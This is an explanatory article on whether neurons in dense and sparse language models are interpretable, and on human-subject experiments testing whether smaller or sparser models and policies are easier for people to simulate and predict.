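*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, but the weights are dense, so this is a test of sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Another language model described 100 of the neurons and used each description to predict whether that neuron would be active on new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss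 and 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

Typically, 12 neurons were enough to reproduce a single prediction of the sparse model. But those 12 neurons have 6,144 weights, because each has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing. By comparison, the quotation-mark circuit of Gao and colleagues has nine edges and works for every prompt in its task.

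Larger dense models may be less mixed than this suggests. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of those examples. The essay estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied were interpretable.

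On this view, many neurons that seem to mix separate meanings have meanings that developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be left out of the audit. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Both percentages could be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work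 together.

Several teams have since tested parts of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. To make a model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, but most of those represented something related to the fact.

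Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in altered models, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Circuits made of dense neurons can also be compact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. The neurons gave an equally sparse description and required no extra network.

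Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share the channels that carry information between layers, because the need for compression is greater there, but not to share neurons, because that would create too much noise. If that is right, a reader could understand the neurons of a dense model one by one and still find it hard to see how they communicate.

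*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, gives evidence on how many neurons a reader would have to follow. The researchers took a mixture-of-experts model and, on each token, switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons do have several unrelated uses.

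inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reproducing everything a model does on a token takes far more neurons than one simple behaviour does, but those are still very large numbers for anyone who hopes to understand a whole model.

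Readable neurons in dense models would weaken the argument for sparse training, but sparse training would still leave fewer connections to examine. Each neuron has 4,096 weights in a dense model with 2,048 channels, compared with a few dozen in OpenAI's sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results fit this distinction between neurons and weights, since almost no single weight in their dense models had a reliable description. However, their dense models were small, while Cammarata's estimate comes from one with 32 billion parameters. To find out what the extra computation achieves, someone would have to apply the same tests to the neurons and weights of a sparse and a dense model of equal ability.

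## Experiments with people: does a smaller model help?

Researchers could test whether sparsity makes a policy easier to understand by showing people the policy and asking them to predict what it will do. A literature search found no study that did this with a policy made sparse by an L1 penalty, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments, mostly published in 2018 and 2019, in which people worked with small classifiers, rule sets and linear models.

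### Running a model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested simulability in Lipton's sense on 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes-or-no answer) and a small neural network, trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a worksheet broke the calculation into single multiplications and additions. Participants first worked out the model's answer for one case, then had to give its answer after a small change to the inputs, without a fresh worksheet.

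The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing gives 50% on each question. Assuming everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, about 20% of people could do it for the network on the original case, compared with 27% for the regression and 54% for the tree. On the changed case, the results for the network were not significantly better than chance.

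These networks were tiny. The one on the worksheet printed in the paper has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and 25 parameters, although the text mentions only one hidden layer. Five of its 18 weights are zero to the precision shown, and one unit always outputs zero, but participants still had to fill in those lines. The worksheet takes 47 operations, counting each multiplication, addition and comparison as one. Leaving out the lines that can't affect the answer would reduce this to 36. Showing some people the full worksheet and others the short one would have tested sparsity directly, but the study compared types of model instead.

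Slack and colleagues also asked whether the number of operations predicts how well people do. Their program counted arithmetic steps, comparisons and memory lookups. In their example tree, a path with five branchings takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. People took longer when the count was higher, and some needed more than 30 minutes for a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

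Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggested that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so something about networks other than their size may have caused the failures.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of if-then rules while keeping the type of model the same. They wrote the rules by hand to describe which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants chose a suitable item, checked a suggested one, or said whether a change in the situation would alter the verdict.

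Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two seconds. Each new concept, such as a named combination of conditions, added about six seconds. The effects of lines and output terms were significant under the study's strict test in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in more rules had no clear effect.

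People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and line than when the rules spelled it out each time. Every hidden unit in a network is this kind of concept, because a reader has to calculate its value before using it in the next layer. If the result carries over from rules to arithmetic, eight weights spread over several layers will be harder to follow than eight weights in one sum.

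None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. However, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The study therefore shows how much complexity slows down people who can do the task, but may leave out people for whom complexity makes the task too hard.

When asked for their opinions, people don't always rate smaller models as more comprehensible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that Allahyari and Lavesson found in 2011 that people judged larger models more comprehensible on a dataset about labour and smaller ones more comprehensible on a dataset about contact lenses. The review notes that such judgements also draw on what people already know about the subject.

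### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing an L1 penalty. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Dropping six inputs barely changed the model's accuracy, which is the kind of simplification a lasso is meant to produce.

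The smaller model has three parameters. It multiplies the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the floor area in square feet by $1,000, adds the results and subtracts $260,000. The larger model has nine parameters.

People who saw the three parameters were best at predicting the model's output. Judging from the reported test statistics, their average error in the first two experiments was about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups. People who saw all nine parameters did worst, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and made larger errors than people who saw none.

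People who saw the small model's coefficients were better at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the large model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better to copy the price their model predicted.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million, far too high, because they added value for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect was small (roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations), and the number of inputs made no clear difference.

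The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

But the researchers had designed the trick apartment by reading those same coefficients and noticing how much a bathroom added to the models' predicted price. Reading the weights seems to help someone looking for a model's weak points in advance, as with the bracket counter and the Pong agents, but it may not help an operator who has to judge one case after another.

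### Studies of policies

A policy makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) come closest to testing people on this kind of model. They trained agents to play Atari games, fitted simpler models to the agents' choices and asked 50 people to trace a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man in four separate situations.

The study didn't compare the tree with a larger or smaller one, so it can't show whether size matters. It reports accuracy and response times only as charts. The printed tree starts by testing feature 13, but the listed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so the questions may belong to another version of the tree.

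The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. None of them has a known meaning, so the policy isn't decomposable. It may still be simulable, because a person can check whether feature 13 is above 0.81 and follow the right branch without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

Predicting single actions is also a poor guide to the outcome of a whole episode. In one of the lunar lander experiments by Qian and colleagues, a decision tree chose the same action as the original agent in 78% of situations, and a logistic regression did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned 46% of the agent's reward, and the regression earned 198%. A person who predicts most of a policy's actions correctly could likewise be wrong about whether it will land safely.

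Other studies test descriptions of policies instead of the policies themselves. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had participants read explanations of simulated search-and-rescue agents and predict the agents' next moves. *From Actions to Words* (2025) had participants match summaries to videos of agents. Neither study tests whether a policy with fewer weights is easier to understand.

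### Measuring simplicity without people

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, most researchers use a stand-in. Each one misses something:

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | How often one decision uses each weight, and how many intermediate results a reader must remember |
| Number of operations | Which operations are hard, and what shortcuts a reader could take |
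| Running time | The effort of reading parts of the policy that a decision doesn't use |
| Program length | How little of the program a single decision may need |
| Number of leaves in a decision tree | The length of the path to a leaf, and what the tests mean |

Kohler and colleagues found that running time and program length are useful measures only if every policy is first rewritten in the same plain, step-by-step code. Before this rewriting, policies of one type scored almost the same whatever their size. They checked both measures against the conclusions of earlier user studies and the time an automatic solver needed to verify each network. For a sparse policy, either measure improves only if the code leaves out the zero weights.

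The number of observations was by far the best predictor of running time in a statistical analysis of their results. This suggests that removing whole inputs may simplify a policy more than removing the same number of weights elsewhere.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measure a tree's simplicity by its number of leaves, the endpoints that specify an action. They convert a neural policy into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, then remove the parts that the agent visits least. After each cut they run the policy again and reject the cut if the reward falls too far. For CartPole, six leaves were enough to maintain performance. For a version of the lunar lander, a tree with 32 leaves averaged a reward of 206, compared with 237 for the original tree with 1,024 leaves.

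That is a 97% reduction in leaves, but the number of operations needed for a single decision falls much less. If both trees are balanced, the path to an action shrinks from ten branchings to five. By Slack and colleagues' counting method, this reduces the operations from 32 to 17, or by 47%.

Counting leaves also doesn't reveal which situations the pruned tree handles badly. Pruning might remove a rarely visited branch that deals with an emergency, and an evaluation based on average reward could miss the loss. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear tests may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that user studies are still needed.

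*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists further properties that a simple count does not measure, including whether the basic units mean anything to the reader, form a hierarchy, and combine in a simple way.

### Counting the work behind one move

Toyer and colleagues write that sparse policies like their eight-parameter one for Triangle Tireworld "can be simulated in one's head", but they did not test this on people or count the operations involved. The operation counts below are new calculations from their printed equations.

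Suppose the car is considering a move to a location with two onward roads. Scoring that move takes these steps:

1. Calculate P for the destination and for the two locations beyond it, with one multiplication and one addition each (6 operations).
2. Calculate M for the two onward roads, with one multiplication each (2 operations).
3. Pick the larger M (1 operation).
4. Calculate Q for the destination, with two multiplications and two additions (4 operations).
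5. Multiply Q by 1.12 to get the score (1 operation).

The total is 14 operations, plus three lookups to see which locations have a spare tyre. Each further onward road adds four operations and one lookup. The next table compares this operation count with those for two of the models that people worked through by hand, all counted the same way and without lookups.

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
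| Tireworld policy, score for one move | 14 |
| Tireworld policy, choice between two such moves | 29 |
| Logistic regression with five inputs | 15 |
| Neural network with two inputs | 47 |

The limit of about 100 operations doesn't apply directly to these figures, because Slack and colleagues also counted memory lookups. Without the lookups, scoring one move takes about as much work as the largest logistic regression in their study. Across all sizes of regression, participants got 64% of the original cases right. Many untrained people would therefore probably make mistakes with the raw equations, even though they have only eight parameters. An engineer with more time and motivation should do better.

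The policy is easier to use than its operation count suggests. The four possible scores are at least 2.1 apart, so a small arithmetic slip won't change the choice. The equations also reduce to the one-line scoring rule, which takes at most two additions. The policy behaves the same in either form, so the number of operations depends partly on how someone writes it down.

Predicting a whole trip takes many such choices. On the largest test map, the ordinary policy needed about 118 actions. If half the moves caused a flat tyre, about 80 of those actions would be moves. Someone who predicted each move with 99% accuracy, with independent errors, would get all 80 right about 45% of the time. A person who noticed that the rule keeps the car on the outside edge could predict the entire route without calculating any scores.
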